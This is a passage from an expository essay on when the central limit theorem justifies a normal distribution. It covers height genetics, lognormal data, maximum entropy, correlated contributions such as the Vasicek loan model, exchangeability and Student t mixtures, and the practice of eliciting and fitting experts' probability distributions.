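Height is the standard textbook example, and geneticists have studied its contributions in great detail. The usual explanation writes a person's height as

$$H = x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n + W,$$

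where each $x_i$ is the effect of one pair of genes and $W$ covers everything that is not genetic. Lyon doubts that the separate effects exist. He compares genes to the authors of a Wikipedia article. If one author adds a false line and another replaces it with three true ones, there is no clear answer to how many lines each contributed. Genes also regulate one another, so the effect of one can depend strongly on others. And $W$ is not small, since about 20% of the variation in height is not genetic.

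Lyon considers two ways to handle dependence between genes. Some versions of the theorem allow weak dependence, as long as fluctuations in one term do not "shift everything forever", in the words of *Central Limit Theorem(s)*. The other way is to bundle dependent genes together and treat each bundle as a single contribution. If 12,000 contributions fell into 1,200 separate bundles of ten, there would still be plenty. But if one gene depends on two others, all three must go in the same bundle, even when the other two are independent of each other. In a well-connected network, most genes could end up in a few giant bundles, and the Lindeberg condition would then fail. Lyon accepts that the real network may be sparse enough to avoid this, but says that someone would have to show it.

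Geneticists have partly shown this for traits like height. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that such traits depend on many inherited factors, each with a small effect, an idea now called the infinitesimal model. Turelli (2017), in *Fisher's infinitesimal model*, notes that Fisher invoked the central limit theorem only informally. Barton, Etheridge and Véber (2017), in *The infinitesimal model*, gave a rigorous proof for the children of given parents. At each position in the genome, a parent passes on one of two copies at random. The genetic part of a child's height therefore differs from the parents' average by a sum of random effects, much like Hagen's elementary errors. With $M$ independently inherited positions, the distribution within a family is normal up to an error of order $1/\sqrt{M}$.

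The proof does not cover a whole population. Barton, Etheridge and Véber stress in *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2023) that selection and population structure can leave the overall distribution "far from normal". Random mating without selection gradually returns it to normal. In each generation, averaging two unrelated parents divides the third cumulant, which measures lopsidedness, by four and the fourth by eight. New variation within families maintains the variance. Breeders and evolutionary biologists widely assume a normal population even under selection. According to Turelli, this assumption is rigorously justified only if the selection is very weak or has a Gaussian form, and why it works as well as it does is still something of a puzzle.

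The 2017 proof also bears on Lyon's worry about interactions. Barton and colleagues write a trait with interacting pairs of genes as

$$Z = \bar{z} + \sum_l \alpha_l + \sum_{l<m} \alpha_{lm}.$$

Here $\alpha_l$ is the average difference that a person's version of gene $l$ makes across the population, and $\alpha_{lm}$ is what genes $l$ and $m$ together add beyond those averages. This largely answers the Wikipedia comparison, because a gene can have a well-defined average effect even if its effect in any one person depends on other genes.

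Whether a sum that includes pair terms is close to normal depends on the pattern of those terms. For example, if an additive trait is normal with mean zero, its square is a sum of many tiny effects of single genes and pairs, but it has a skewness of 2.8, while a normal distribution has zero skewness. The pair terms in the square all reflect the same underlying total, so they cannot offset one another as independent terms would. If each gene interacts with only a few others, the sum can still approach a normal distribution.

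Recent data strongly support the claim that the genetic effects on height are many and small. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo et al., 2022) analysed data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. The review *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases Among Six Mutually Exclusive Entities* reports that these account for nearly all the heritability that common variants contribute among Europeans. In *Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* (2023), a simple sum over 3,198 variants explained 31.6% of the variance in height among 158,951 people, an average of about 0.01% per variant.

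The evidence on interactions is less settled. *Open problems in human trait genetics* (2022) describes a common view that genes interact constantly inside cells but that this adds little to the variation between people. Consistent with that view, *A biobank-scale test of marginal epistasis reveals genome-wide signals* (2025) covered 53 traits in 291,273 people and found only 16 cases in which a variant clearly interacted with the rest of the genome. But *Discovering non-additive heritability using additive GWAS summary statistics* (2024) found evidence of interactions between nearby variants, which was most significant for height among the 25 traits examined. *Using machine learning to predict and analyze complex trait diseases* (2026) cites an estimate across 70 traits that interactions contribute a quarter to a half as much variance as additive effects, though the samples were too small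 to measure this accurately.

Height therefore comes closer to meeting the theorem's conditions than Lyon suggests. But establishing this took a century of theory and data on millions of people, and an analyst who has only three percentiles from an expert has nothing comparable.

### Whether nature adds or multiplies

Height may not be the best example of a normal distribution. Lyon cites a 2001 survey by Eckhard Limpert and colleagues, who argued that lognormal distributions are more common in nature than normal ones. They found no original measurements that fitted a normal distribution but not a lognormal one. They explained this by arguing that the laws of chemistry and physics mostly multiply quantities. For instance, the speed of a simple chemical reaction depends on the concentrations of the reactants multiplied together. Growth is also multiplicative, since one more division doubles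 a population of bacteria and one fewer halves it.

Limpert and Stahel (2011), in *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution*, offer a quick test for quantities that cannot be negative. If the mean minus two standard deviations is below zero, a normal distribution is a poor description. One published study reported insulin concentrations in rats with a mean of 296 and a standard deviation of 172. Under a normal distribution, 4% of the rats would have negative insulin concentrations. In 1,573 honey samples, the concentration of HMF had a mean of 10.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8. A normal distribution would make a fifth of those concentrations negative, while a lognormal distribution fits them well.

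The survey is weaker evidence that these quantities arise by multiplication than it seems. A lognormal with a small spread looks like a normal, so it will fit nearly any positive data that a normal fits, whatever process produced them. Limpert and Stahel also found many of their examples by browsing journals. They accept that quantities which can be negative, such as angles, may be normal without being lognormal.

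Height shows how hard it can be to tell a normal distribution from a lognormal one. Limpert and Stahel tested Fisher's data on 1,164 men and obtained p-values of 0.48 for the lognormal and 0.13 for the normal, so the data ruled out neither. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 4% of the mean, and a lognormal with that spread has a skewness of only 0.12. Chance alone produces a skewness of about 0.07 in either direction in a sample of 1,164, but less than 0.005 in a sample of 300,000. *The limits of normal approximation for adult height* (2021) used data on hundreds of thousands of people, which was enough to show the difference. A normal model needed terms for interactions between sex, environment and genes, while a lognormal model could keep the effects additive.

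The choice between a normal and a lognormal distribution matters most for unusual heights. If the mean is 175 cm and the standard deviation 7 cm, a man's chance of being taller than 203 cm is 1 in 32,000 under the normal and about 1 in 10,500 under the lognormal.

### The maximum-entropy argument

A different justification for the normal distribution requires no knowledge of contributions at all. The entropy of a distribution with density $p$ is

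$$h(p) = -\int p(x)\,\log p(x)\,dx,$$

which is larger when the probability is more evenly spread. Among all distributions over the whole number line with a given mean and variance, the normal has the greatest entropy. For advocates of maximum entropy, writes Cook (2008), in *Four characterizations of the normal distribution*, this is the most important way to characterise it.

The proof is short. Let $q$ be the normal density and $p$ any other density with the same mean and variance. The logarithm of $q$ is a quadratic function of $x$, so its average depends only on the mean and variance and is the same under $p$ as under $q$. It follows that

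$$h(q) - h(p) = \int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx,$$

and the right-hand side is a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, which is never negative. With a variance of 1, for example, the entropy is 1.42 for the normal, 1.40 for the logistic and 1.24 for a flat distribution.

The normal distribution has the most entropy of any distribution with a given mean and variance, and Lyon suggests that this might explain measured bell curves better than the central limit theorem does. For example, engineers fix the target strength of a steel part and the spread they will tolerate, and the distribution of strengths otherwise tends towards disorder. Lyon admits that this explanation has a serious difficulty. Entropy is often taken to measure a person's information, and it is unclear why anyone's information should determine how strong steel parts are. Belief distributions avoid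 this difficulty because they describe a person's information.

The normal distribution is therefore a reasonable choice for someone who knows only a mean and a variance, because it assumes as little as possible beyond them. That does not make it accurate or cautious. If we knew only that next week's admissions had a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.6, the chance of more than 150 admissions could be anywhere from zero to nearly 9%. Under a normal distribution, it is about 0.07%.

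The result also depends on the scale. Someone who knows the mean and variance of a journey's duration gets a normal distribution for the duration, but someone who knows them for the average speed gets a normal distribution for the speed, and therefore a skewed one for the duration. If the mean and variance describe the logarithm of a quantity, the same principle leads to a lognormal distribution for the quantity.

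*Maximum Entropy Distributions* (Corfield, 2008) points out that different constraints give different curves. For a quantity that cannot be negative and has a known mean, the maximum entropy distribution is exponential. Adding a known standard deviation smaller than the mean gives a bell curve cut off at zero. The cutoff hardly matters for the hospital manager, whose mean is more than six standard deviations above zero. But if the standard deviation is larger than the mean, as it is for HMF in honey, there is no maximum entropy distribution, because for any distribution that meets the constraints, another has slightly more entropy.

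Experts also rarely give a mean and a variance. The percentiles that the manager's colleague gave, 80, 100 and 160, determine neither. The maximum-entropy distribution for a set of percentiles spreads the probability evenly between each one and the next. Without an upper limit on admissions, no such distribution exists, because spreading the top 10% over a longer range always increases the entropy. If the analyst sets limits of 0 and 300, the density has four flat steps. It jumps 16-fold at 80 admissions and drops more than ninefold at 160. The manager's symmetric answers would also produce a stepped density.

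## Why the contributions must be independent in the expert's mind

A bell curve for men's heights is a frequency distribution. It gives the share of men at each height, and we can check it by measuring more men. The hospital manager's belief distribution for next week's admissions concerns a single number that will occur once. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan notes that a scatter diagram of two such unknown quantities would contain only one point. Correlation and independence therefore describe the expert's uncertainty about where that point lies, and O'Hagan calls independence "a subjective judgment".

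When the central limit theorem is applied to an expert's beliefs, it requires that learning about some contributions would not change what the expert expects of the others. Contributions can easily fail this requirement even if they have no physical influence on one another.

### A coin of unknown bias

*Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012), a set of online notes, has a simple example with two trick coins. One lands heads 75% of the time and the other 25%. Suppose a gambler picks one at random and doesn't know which she has. The tosses are physically independent, and her probability of heads on the first toss is 50%. But if that toss lands heads, her probability that she has the heads-biased coin rises to 75%, and her probability of heads on the second toss rises to

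$$0.75 \times 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.625.$$

After $n$ tosses with $h$ heads, the odds that she has the heads-biased coin are $3^{2h-n}$ to 1. Seven heads in ten tosses give odds of 81 to 1.

Suppose she has to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses before making any. If she knew the coin was fair, she would give a 96% chance to a total between 40 and 60. With the trick coin, she also thinks each toss has a 50% chance of heads, but she gives that range only a 0.07% chance. Her belief distribution for the trick coin has one hump around 25 and another around 75.

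If she thought every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely, her probability of exactly $k$ heads in $n$ tosses would be

$$\int_0^1 \binom{n}{k}\,\theta^k(1-\theta)^{n-k}\,d\theta = \frac{1}{n+1},$$

whatever the value of $k$. All 101 possible totals for 100 tosses are equally likely, and so are all 1,000,001 for a million tosses. The distribution stays flat however many tosses she adds. In a long run the share of heads settles close to the coin's bias, so her belief about the share takes the shape of her belief about the bias.

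O'Neill (2009), in *Exchangeability, Correlation, and Bayes' Effect*, describes how the two main schools of statistics treat this case. Frequentists regard the bias as a fixed constant and call the tosses independent. Bayesians give the unknown bias a probability distribution, so for them the tosses are correlated. O'Neill points out that frequentists also use past tosses to predict future ones, which is odd if the tosses really are independent. For elicitation the choice is already made, because a belief distribution is a Bayesian object. O'Neill's formula for the correlation between any two tosses is

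$$\rho = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\theta)}{E(\theta)\,(1-E(\theta))},$$

where $\theta$ is the bias. It gives a correlation of 1/4 for the two trick coins and 1/3 when every bias is equally likely. The correlation is zero only if the gambler knows the bias.

Nuclear safety analysts face the same problem. Suppose a plant has two identical valves, and an engineer thinks this type of valve is equally likely to have a 0.1% or a 1.9% chance of failing when needed, so her probability that a particular valve fails is 1%. If she treated the valves as independent, she would put the chance of both failing at 1 in 10,000. The correct figure is the average of 0.1% squared and 1.9% squared, about 1.8 in 10,000, because one failure would be evidence that this type of valve is unreliable. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, calls this "epistemic correlation" in guidance from 2009. The guidance distinguishes it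 from common-cause failure, in which one physical event, such as a flood, disables several components, and analysts have to allow for both.

### How small correlations add up

Suppose there are $n$ contributions, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, and every pair has correlation $\rho$. The variance of their sum is the total of the individual variances plus a covariance of $\rho\sigma^2$ for each ordered pair. There are $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs, so

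$$\mathrm{Var}(S_n) = n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2 = n\sigma^2\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

With 100 independent contributions and $\sigma = 1$, the variance of their sum is 100 and the standard deviation is 10. If $\rho$ is 0.2, the 9,900 covariances add 1,980 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to 45.6.

A one-factor model shows where the extra variance comes from. With $\sigma = 1$, write each contribution as

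$$X_i = \sqrt{\rho}\;Y + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;Z_i,$$

where $Y$ is a shared unknown, the $Z_i$ are separate effects, and all of them are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Any two contributions then have correlation $\rho$, because both contain $Y$. Adding them up gives

$$S_n = n\sqrt{\rho}\;Y + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sum_i Z_i.$$

The first term has variance $n^2\rho$, or 2,000 in this example, and the second has variance $n(1-\rho)$, or 80. The shared unknown $Y$ therefore supplies about 96% of the variance, a share that grows with $n$, and the sum has roughly the shape of $Y$. The separate effects partly cancel, as in the theorem, but $Y$ enters every contribution with the same sign and so does not cancel.

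| Number of contributions | Standard deviation if independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.2 | Share of variance from the shared unknown when ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 71% |
| 100 | 10 | 45.6 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 448 | 99.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,473 | 99.96% |

If $Y$ has the shape of an exponential distribution, with a skewness of 2, the sum of 100 contributions has a skewness of 1.9, compared with 0.2 for the total of the 100 independent hospital stays.

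The effective number of contributions is the number of independent contributions that would give an average with the same precision. *Central Limit Theorem(s)* treats the growth of this number as the real requirement behind the theorem. If every pair of contributions has the same positive correlation $\rho$, the effective number is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, which never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\rho = 0.2$, the average of a million contributions is no more precise than the average of five independent ones.

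The pattern of the correlations matters as well as their size. If the 100 contributions form a line and each has a correlation of 0.2 with its immediate neighbours only, the standard deviation of the sum is 11.8, and versions of the theorem for weak dependence can still apply. Problems arise when an unknown affects all or a large fraction of the contributions.

Such an unknown can matter even if the correlation is far too small to notice. O'Neill discusses a Belgian euro coin that landed heads in 140 of 250 spins, and imagines a sceptic whose initial belief about its bias has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.01. For this sceptic, the correlation between two spins is 0.0004, and seeing the 140 heads raises the probability of heads on the next spin only to 0.5055. Over 250 spins, the correlation increases the standard deviation of the total number of heads by 5%. Over 10,000 spins,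 it increases the standard deviation from 50 to 112, and the unknown bias accounts for 80% of the variance.

The hospital manager's standard deviation is 15.6, compared with about 10 from chance alone. If the rest of the variance comes from the unknown level of illness, her belief about the expected total has a standard deviation of 12, which accounts for nearly 60% of the variance. The implied correlation between two residents' admissions is even smaller here, at about 0.000014. She could reasonably say that learning of one stranger's admission would not change her belief about another's, but the theorem would still not justify a normal distribution for the total.

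### Correlation does not rule out a normal distribution

Correlated contributions can have a normal sum. In the one-factor model, the sum is exactly normal for any value of $\rho$ if $Y$ and all the $Z_i$ are normal. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a normal sum when contributions are correlated, so the analyst needs a separate reason to believe that the shared unknown is normal.

A normal distribution might still be justified if the shared unknown is itself a sum of many small effects. The level of illness in a town, for example, depends on the weather, the viruses in circulation, school holidays and much else. The analyst would have to check the theorem's conditions again for these effects, because a few of them may dominate, or the expert may be unsure of something that affects several at once.

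A normal shared unknown is also not enough if the contributions respond to it unevenly. Vasicek (2002), in *The Distribution of Loan Portfolio Value*, gives an important example from banking. A borrower defaults if the value of its assets falls below what it owes. Asset values depend partly on the economy, $Y$, which has a standard normal distribution, and partly on each company's own luck. If the economy were known, defaults would be independent, each with probability

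$$p(Y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)-\sqrt{\rho}\;Y}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right).$$

Here $p$ is the overall chance of default, $\rho$ is the correlation between two companies' asset values, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. In a very large portfolio, the share of loans that default is almost exactly $p(Y)$, a nonlinear function of the state of the economy $Y$. The lender's uncertainty about that share therefore comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the economy.

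With $p = 1\%$ and $\rho = 0.4$, only about 0.13% of the loans default in an average economy ($Y = 0$), but about 31% default in the worst economy in a thousand. Vasicek calculates that a lender who wants no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of running out of capital must hold enough to cover 11.0 standard deviations of loss. If losses were normally distributed, 3.1 would be enough. A lender who assumed they were would hold enough to cover defaults on about 9.6% of its loans, and would have a nearly 2% chance of running out, almost 20 times the intended risk.

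The portfolio meets the theorem's other conditions. It contains many loans, and Vasicek shows that their sizes can differ as long as a few don't dominate. The result also doesn't seem to depend on there being only one shared unknown. In a simulation of a real bank's 479 loans with fourteen common factors, Vasicek's formula still fitted the tail of the losses reasonably well.

### Exchangeable contributions and mixtures of normals

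The coin and the loans are examples of a general result. A series of unknown quantities is exchangeable for an expert if reordering them leaves her beliefs unchanged. The gambler's tosses are exchangeable, since she gives heads-heads-tails the same probability as tails-heads-heads. Exchangeability is weaker than independence and often more realistic. It requires only that she has no reason to treat one toss differently from another.

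Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that any infinite exchangeable series is a mixture of independent ones. So the expert's beliefs are the same as if someone had first drawn a distribution at random and then drawn every contribution independently from it. In the coin example, the first draw selects the bias.

The series must be able to continue indefinitely. If a dealer shuffles one red card and one black card and turns them over, the two colours are exchangeable but negatively correlated, because if the first card is red, the second must be black. O'Neill shows that the members of an infinite exchangeable series can't be negatively correlated. Uncertainty about a common mean therefore always makes the sum more uncertain than it would be if the contributions were independent.

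De Finetti's theorem leads to a central limit theorem for exchangeable contributions. Let $\theta$ stand for everything the contributions have in common. If the expert knew $\theta$, they would be independent, with some mean $m(\theta)$ and standard deviation $s(\theta)$, and their sum would be roughly normal. Because she doesn't know it, her belief about the sum is an average of these normal distributions, weighted by her probabilities for $\theta$:

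$$P(S_n \le x) \approx \int \Phi\!\left(\frac{x-n\,m(\theta)}{\sqrt{n}\;s(\theta)}\right) p(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

This is a mixture of normals, which can have two humps, a long tail on one side or almost any other shape. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2012) show in *Central Limit Theorem with Exchangeable Summands and Mixtures of Stable Laws* that when the contributions have infinite variance, the limit is a mixture of stable laws, a family that includes the normal and the Cauchy.

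Blum, Chernoff and colleagues (1958), in *Central Limit Theorems for Interchangeable Processes*, worked out when the mixture reduces to the ordinary theorem. Shift and rescale the contributions so that, in the expert's beliefs, each has mean 0 and variance 1. Then $S_n/\sqrt{n}$ approaches a standard normal distribution if and only if, for every pair,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, X_j) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Cov}(X_i^2, X_j^2) = 0.$$

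Given $\theta$, the contributions are independent, so the first covariance equals the average of $m(\theta)^2$. This average is zero only if $m(\theta)$ is always zero, so if the covariance is zero, the expert must be certain of the mean. The second covariance is the variance of $E[X^2 \mid \theta]$, so if it is also zero, she must be certain of the spread too. For yes-or-no contributions, such as coin tosses and hospital admissions, a single probability determines both the mean and the spread, so the ordinary theorem applies to an exchangeable series only if the contributions are fully independent.

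The manager's case falls between independence and complete domination by the shared unknown, since chance and the level of illness both matter to her. Blum and colleagues have a theorem for this case too. If the contributions' common mean is uncertain by an amount comparable to the chance variation in their average, the limiting distribution is that of the sum of a normal quantity and the shared unknown, with the two independent. This distribution is normal if and only if the shared unknown is normal.

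How far the total departs from a normal depends on how much of the variance comes from the shared unknown. Suppose the manager's belief about the level of illness had a skewness of 2. If that level supplied 59% of the variance, her total would have a skewness of about 0.9. If it supplied only 10%, the skewness would be about 0.06, and a normal would serve well for most purposes. This may help to explain why allowing for shared ignorance has usually made very little difference to estimates of average total risk in the nuclear industry, as *How to Treat SOKC Effects in PSA Quantification* (Choi, 2017) reports. One reason is that many diverse components contribute to the risk. Another is that plant-specific data reduce the number of estimates that rest on the same evidence.

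### When the spread is the shared unknown

The condition on squares covers contributions that are uncorrelated but still dependent. Suppose a surveyor's measurement error is the sum of many small errors that are equally likely to be positive or negative, but she doesn't know how precise her instrument is. One small error gives her no clue about the direction of the next, so the errors are uncorrelated. They are still dependent, because an unusually large error suggests that the instrument is poor and that other errors will be large too.

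Her belief about the total error is a mixture of normals with the same centre and different widths. If $v$ is the unknown variance, a normal with that variance has an average fourth power of $3v^2$, so the excess kurtosis of the mixture is

$$\frac{3E[v^2]}{E[v]^2} - 3 = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{E[v]^2}.$$

This is positive whenever the variance is uncertain. Her distribution is symmetric with a single peak, but its tails are heavier than those of a normal with the same standard deviation. Adding more small errors does not make it normal, because the unknown precision affects all of them.

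Fortini and colleagues include an extreme example. Let $\tau$ be 1 divided by the standard deviation, and suppose that the surveyor's belief about $\tau$ is the positive half of a standard normal curve. Averaging the normal densities over $\tau$ gives

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-\tau^2x^2/2}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-\tau^2/2}\,d\tau = \frac{1}{\pi(1+x^2)}.$$

This is the Cauchy distribution, which also described the lamp's flashes on the wall. Every normal in the mixture has a finite variance, but the mixture's variance is infinite because the surveyor gives too much probability to very imprecise instruments.

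The Cauchy is one member of the Student t family, which arises when belief about $1/\sigma^2$ follows a gamma distribution. With centre $\mu$ and scale $s$, its density is proportional to

$$\left(1+\frac{(x-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The number $\nu$, called the degrees of freedom, measures how well the expert knows the spread. A value of 5 corresponds roughly to having learned the spread from five previous errors. A value of 1 gives the Cauchy distribution, and as $\nu$ increases the curve approaches a normal distribution.

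A Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom also fits the hospital manager's 80, 100 and 120 exactly, but it gives a chance of about 1 in 140 of more than 150 admissions, ten times the chance under the normal distribution. An analyst can't tell from her three answers whether she is sure of the spread, and would have to ask how much she thinks admissions vary from week to week and how sure she is of that.

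### Modelling the shared unknown separately

The argument for a normal distribution can still hold if the analyst applies it only to the part of the uncertainty that meets its conditions. The analyst first asks the expert what she could learn that would change her expectations about many contributions at once. The analyst then elicits a distribution for that shared unknown, in whatever shape the expert's answers support, and uses a normal distribution only for the variation that would remain if the expert knew it.

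A computer can combine the two parts by simulation. It draws a value for the shared unknown, uses that value in every contribution the unknown affects, adds a random draw from the normal remainder, and repeats this thousands of times. The NRC's guidance uses this method for valves and pumps, with one draw of the failure rate for all components whose rates were estimated from the same data.

Elicitation specialists call the broader technique elaboration: rewriting a quantity in terms of others that the expert regards as independent. O'Hagan (2012) discusses it in detail in *Probabilistic uncertainty specification*. His workshop on health services in 2035 used it to forecast the number of long-term conditions among people aged 85 and over. The project treated this number as the product of the rate in 2012, the percentage change in that rate and the size of the population in 2035. Good data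 existed for the 2012 rate and the population size, so the experts had to judge only the change. They rejected a symmetric Student t distribution for it because it missed the skewness in their judgements, and settled on a lognormal shifted to start at −2%.

Elaboration also spares experts from making conditional judgements, such as the median of one quantity if another turned out to be at its upper tertile (the value with a one-third chance of being exceeded). O'Hagan considers these appreciably harder than judgements about a single quantity, and says there is essentially no research on which conditional judgements experts make most reliably.

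For the manager's colleague, who gave 80, 100 and 160, the obvious shared unknown is flu. Suppose he says there is a 20% chance it arrives next week. If it does, he expects about 160 admissions, with a standard deviation of 15. If it doesn't, he expects about 96, with a standard deviation of 13.6. The mixture of these two normal distributions matches all three original answers. It gives a 15% chance of more than 150 admissions, compared with about 1 in 1,500 for the single normal that best fitted his answers.

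Other combinations would also fit the three percentiles he gave, so the analyst has to ask him about flu. Even for a week without flu, his standard deviation is 13.6, larger than the 9.8 that chance alone would produce, so it includes some uncertainty about the level of ordinary illness.

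## When an analyst may override what the expert said

The manager's colleague had a reason for his lopsided answers of 80, 100 and 160, which the analyst found by asking about flu. Under Adamczewski's argument, an analyst could sometimes impose a normal distribution on such answers anyway. The analyst might do this to correct a reporting slip, which requires evidence about how the expert thinks, or to replace the expert's belief with a better one, which requires evidence about the quantity itself.

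An override is safest when the evidence for it is so strong that the expert would agree to it anyway. Suppose someone has to predict the number of heads in 100 tosses of a coin she knows to be fair, and gives 40, 50 and 70 as her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The correct figures are about 44, 50 and 56. She gives a 10% chance to 70 heads or more, when the true chance is about 1 in 25,000. An analyst can safely replace her numbers, but he has little need to do so without her agreement, because she would probably accept the correction once he explained it. If she still refused, she might suspect that the coin is biased, and then the argument for a normal distribution would fail.

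### How rough the answers are

The argument for correcting an expert's slips is that stated probabilities are imprecise. They depend partly on how the question is asked, as O'Hagan shows in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* with exercises from his training courses. He asked about 180 people for the probabilities that the 2011 census had counted more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and more than 8 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities for both, on average. In a smaller exercise, he asked how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics. People gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was one category, and a total of 10.4% when he split it into two.

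An analyst can reasonably treat an expert's answers as noisy readings of an underlying belief. Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022) do this for economic forecasters in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*. They assume that each forecaster reports a distorted version of his underlying probabilities. Before looking at the data, they expect a typical distortion of about 2.5 percentage points when the underlying probability is 50%. If an analyst also has good grounds for thinking that the belief is normal, he can fit a normal distribution to the answers to smooth out errors of this size.

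But rough answers also make it harder to show that a belief is normal. In *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions*, Gosling's imagined expert gives a median and quartiles that match a normal. A normal, a Student t with five degrees of freedom and a Cauchy can each fit these three values exactly. If she also gave the normal's 10th and 90th percentiles, precise answers would rule out the Cauchy. However, experts can often judge probabilities only to the nearest 0.05, so her "90th percentile" could be anything from the 87.5th to the 92.5th. When Gosling also allows the values to be off by a twentieth of a standard deviation, all three types of curve fit all five answers.

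On the scale of hospital admissions, this expert's five answers would be about 81, 90, 100, 110 and 119. The chance of more than 150 admissions is about 1 in 2,700 under the normal distribution and about 1 in 19 under a Cauchy distribution that stays within Gosling's margins.

An analyst can use the same margins to check whether a slip plausibly explains answers that don't fit a normal. Suppose an expert gives 80, 100 and 125 as her 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and each percentile may be off by 2.5 points. A normal with a mean of 101 and a standard deviation of 18 puts those values at its 12th, 48th and 91st percentiles, so her belief could well be normal. With the same allowance, a normal can fit a 90th percentile of up to about 127, but not the colleague's 160, even if he also rounded all his answers to the nearest ten. An analyst who calls his 160 a slip has to assume a much larger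 error, such as a misunderstanding of the question, and could check by asking him.

### Whose belief the result is

A lopsided answer may be the only sign that an expert knows something the analyst doesn't. For example, a doctor may remember one terrible winter without being able to say how it should affect a forecast. If she gives a high 90th percentile because of it and the analyst fits a symmetric curve, the result won't reflect that memory.

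When a distribution combines several experts' answers, O'Hagan suggests asking, ["Whose probability distribution is this?"]. A mathematical average of their curves may not represent anyone's belief. SHELF, a package of documents and software that he developed with Jeremy Oakley, deals with this by asking the group what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing their discussion. The same question applies when an analyst imposes a normal distribution on one expert's skewed answers. That distribution isn't the expert's belief, so the analyst should present it as his own and be ready to defend it.

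An analyst may have beliefs of his own and treat an expert's answers as evidence, but he then has to take that evidence seriously. If the colleague's belief were normal, the colleague would be very unlikely to answer 80, 100 and 160, so those answers should make the analyst less confident that a normal is right. An analyst who is certain of the normal whatever the expert says has no reason to ask for more than two percentiles, because two are enough to determine a normal distribution.

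The argument for overriding is stronger when the expert's mistake is in arithmetic or probability. An expert can know a great deal about each part of a quantity but misjudge how the parts combine. For example, she may add up the worst case for every part and call the total her 90th percentile, although independent parts would almost never all go badly together. The analyst can then replace her total while still using what she knows about the parts.

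### Showing experts the fitted curve

A simple remedy for both slips and bad fits is to show the expert what the fitted curve implies and let her change her answers. Gosling recommends this and suggests showing her the tertiles (the one-third and two-thirds points), but he warns that feedback cannot make her judgements perfectly precise. The table illustrates this difficulty by showing what his three curves imply for an expert whose median is 100 admissions and whose quartiles are 90 and 110.

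| Curve through the same quartiles | Upper tertile | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 106 | 119 | 134 |
| Student t, five degrees of freedom | 106 | 120 | 146 |
| Cauchy | 106 | 131 | 418 |

The tertiles would not help her choose. The 99th percentiles would rule out the Cauchy, since a hospital manager can easily see that 418 admissions is absurd. Choosing between 134 and 146 is much harder, because people judge small probabilities badly.

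Feedback is also of little use if the analyst has considered only one kind of curve. Oakley explains that the SHELF software selects which distributions to fit based on the limits the analyst enters. With no limits, it fits only a normal and a Student t with three degrees of freedom, both symmetric. Entering a lower limit adds the lognormal, the gamma and a skewed relative of the Student t, and entering an upper limit too adds the beta. For hospital admissions, a lower limit of zero is enough to include skewed distributions. However, these limits describe only which values are possible, not whether the quantity is a sum.

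By default, the software plots the fitted distribution with the smallest squared error. In one of Oakley's examples, an expert gives quartiles of 25, 30 and 35 for a candidate's percentage of the vote. The normal and the Student t both fit perfectly apart from rounding error, and the software selects the normal because its rounding error is smaller. Yet the Student t gives the candidate a 2.8% chance of winning more than half the vote, nearly eight times the chance under the normal.

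During feedback in O'Hagan's workshop on health services, the facilitator pointed out that the group's final curve made a change below −2% impossible. The experts knew that such a change might be possible, but they considered it too unlikely to matter and accepted the curve. Because they knowingly agreed to this small distortion, it is quite different from one imposed by an analyst.

Clinical trials rarely seem to follow this practice in full. More than half of the publications that Morgan and colleagues reviewed used some version of SHELF, which recommends comparing several distributions, yet almost none reported doing so. Very few explained how they had fitted their curves. In some studies, researchers asked experts directly for the mean and standard deviation of a normal distribution, so the experts could not express a lopsided belief. The review also cites evidence that people are bad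 at judging standard deviations. Some teams did better by letting experts see their curve on a screen and revise it until they were satisfied.

### Normal curves and professional forecasters

Economists can test curves on a long record of experts' probabilities from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has run every quarter since 1968. Each forecaster divides 100% among ranges, or bins, of possible inflation and economic growth. Inflation is roughly a weighted average of a great many price changes, but that isn't enough to justify a normal distribution for a forecaster's beliefs about it. Energy costs and central bank policy move many prices together, so the forecaster doesn't see the price changes as independent.

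In *Inflation Forecast Uncertainty* (2000), Giordani and Söderlind fitted normal distributions to forecasters' averaged probabilities for inflation from 1969 to 1999. They chose the normal because the averages looked fairly bell-shaped and the normal was convenient. It fitted most bins in most years. They left 1985 out of most of the analysis because forecasters that year put 60% of the probability in the open-ended bottom bin, which gave almost no information about the distribution's shape.

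The normals' 80% intervals contained actual inflation in 84% of years when their standard deviation was that of the averaged probabilities, but in only 68% when it was the typical individual forecaster's. This suggests that individual forecasters were overconfident, although three decades is a small sample. Overconfidence is a reason to widen an expert's distribution, but not to make it normal.

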